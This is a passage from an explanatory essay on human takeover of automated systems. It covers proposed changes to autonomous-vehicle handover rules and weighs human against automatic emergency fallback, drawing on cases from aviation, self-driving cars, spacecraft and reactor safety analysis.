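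Governments are already asking for changes to the part about handovers, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists the requests. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council point out that the text does not clearly define when a car-initiated handover begins. Without an agreed starting point, two manufacturers could report different takeover times for the same event.

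The same group wants a clearer definition of a driver who is "suitably engaged". The driver would have to be in a physical position to operate the controls and have responded appropriately to the handover, but could look at several relevant areas instead of only one. If the driver was not engaged when the time ran out, the car would have to fall back to a mitigated risk condition. Britain has asked for work on what a car should do when remote support does not arrive, the problem behind Waymo's stalled cars. According to a separate proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), regulators have not fully explored how the fallback should differ between cars with and without a fallback driver.

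The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules but described them as a beginning and not as definitive validation of the technology.

### Should a person be the fallback in an emergency?

Many of these rules assume that a person should be able to step in. A designer could instead have the machine handle urgent fallback by itself, always reaching a safe state before it calls someone.

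The main argument for doing so is that people are slow and unreliable at taking over control. The evidence includes the few drivers who need far longer than average to do it, the Air France crew, and the Uber operator in Tempe. Training and better displays help, but nobody has shown that they make a person dependable within a few seconds.

The LOPA figures support the same conclusion. Replacing the reactor's operator with a second, fully independent shutdown system that failed 1 time in 100 would reduce how often the temperature exceeds its limit from once in 10,000 years to once in 100,000. Real shutdown systems are rarely fully independent, so the gain would be smaller. But engineers can test such a system hundreds of times, which they can't do with an operator's response to a fault that occurs once a decade.

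The reason to keep a person is to handle faults that nobody anticipated. An automatic fallback does what its designers planned, even when that is wrong. The Cruise car moved to the side of the road with a woman underneath it, and Mars Global Surveyor's protective mode overheated the spacecraft's battery. A person who understood either situation would have chosen differently.

People have also handled machine failures successfully in very little time. In January 2009, birds disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 at low altitude, and the crew landed the aircraft on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later. All 155 people on board survived. The captain started the auxiliary power unit before the checklist called for it, which kept the aircraft's automatic stall protection working. However, the pilots were already flying the climb when the engines failed, so their success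 is weaker evidence of how an operator would perform after watching a screen for six hours without needing to act.

Accident reports and famous rescues are both biased samples of how well people take over from machines. Investigators write long reports about people who failed to save a machine, but seldom hear of an operator who opened the spare cooling line in time. Famous rescues overrepresent successes. Counting both failures and successes would require records of every handoff, including the uneventful ones, and few industries publish them.

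The disagreement is narrower than it appears, because a person can be poor at responding in ten seconds but good at diagnosing a strange fault in an hour. If the machine can reach a stable state without help, it is better for it to do so before asking a person to step in. The reactor's controller could cut the feed when it calls the operator at minute 5, which, under the earlier assumptions, gives the operator 40 minutes to act instead of 10. By the 2001 handbook's figures, a response that might always fail with 10 minutes available would fail at most one time in ten with 40.

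This solution does not work if the automatic response is dangerous or if no stable state exists. An aircraft with no working engines has to come down within minutes, and someone or something has to choose where. Software could replace the pilot in that decision only if it chose at least as well in situations its designers never listed, and a simulator cannot test it on those situations.
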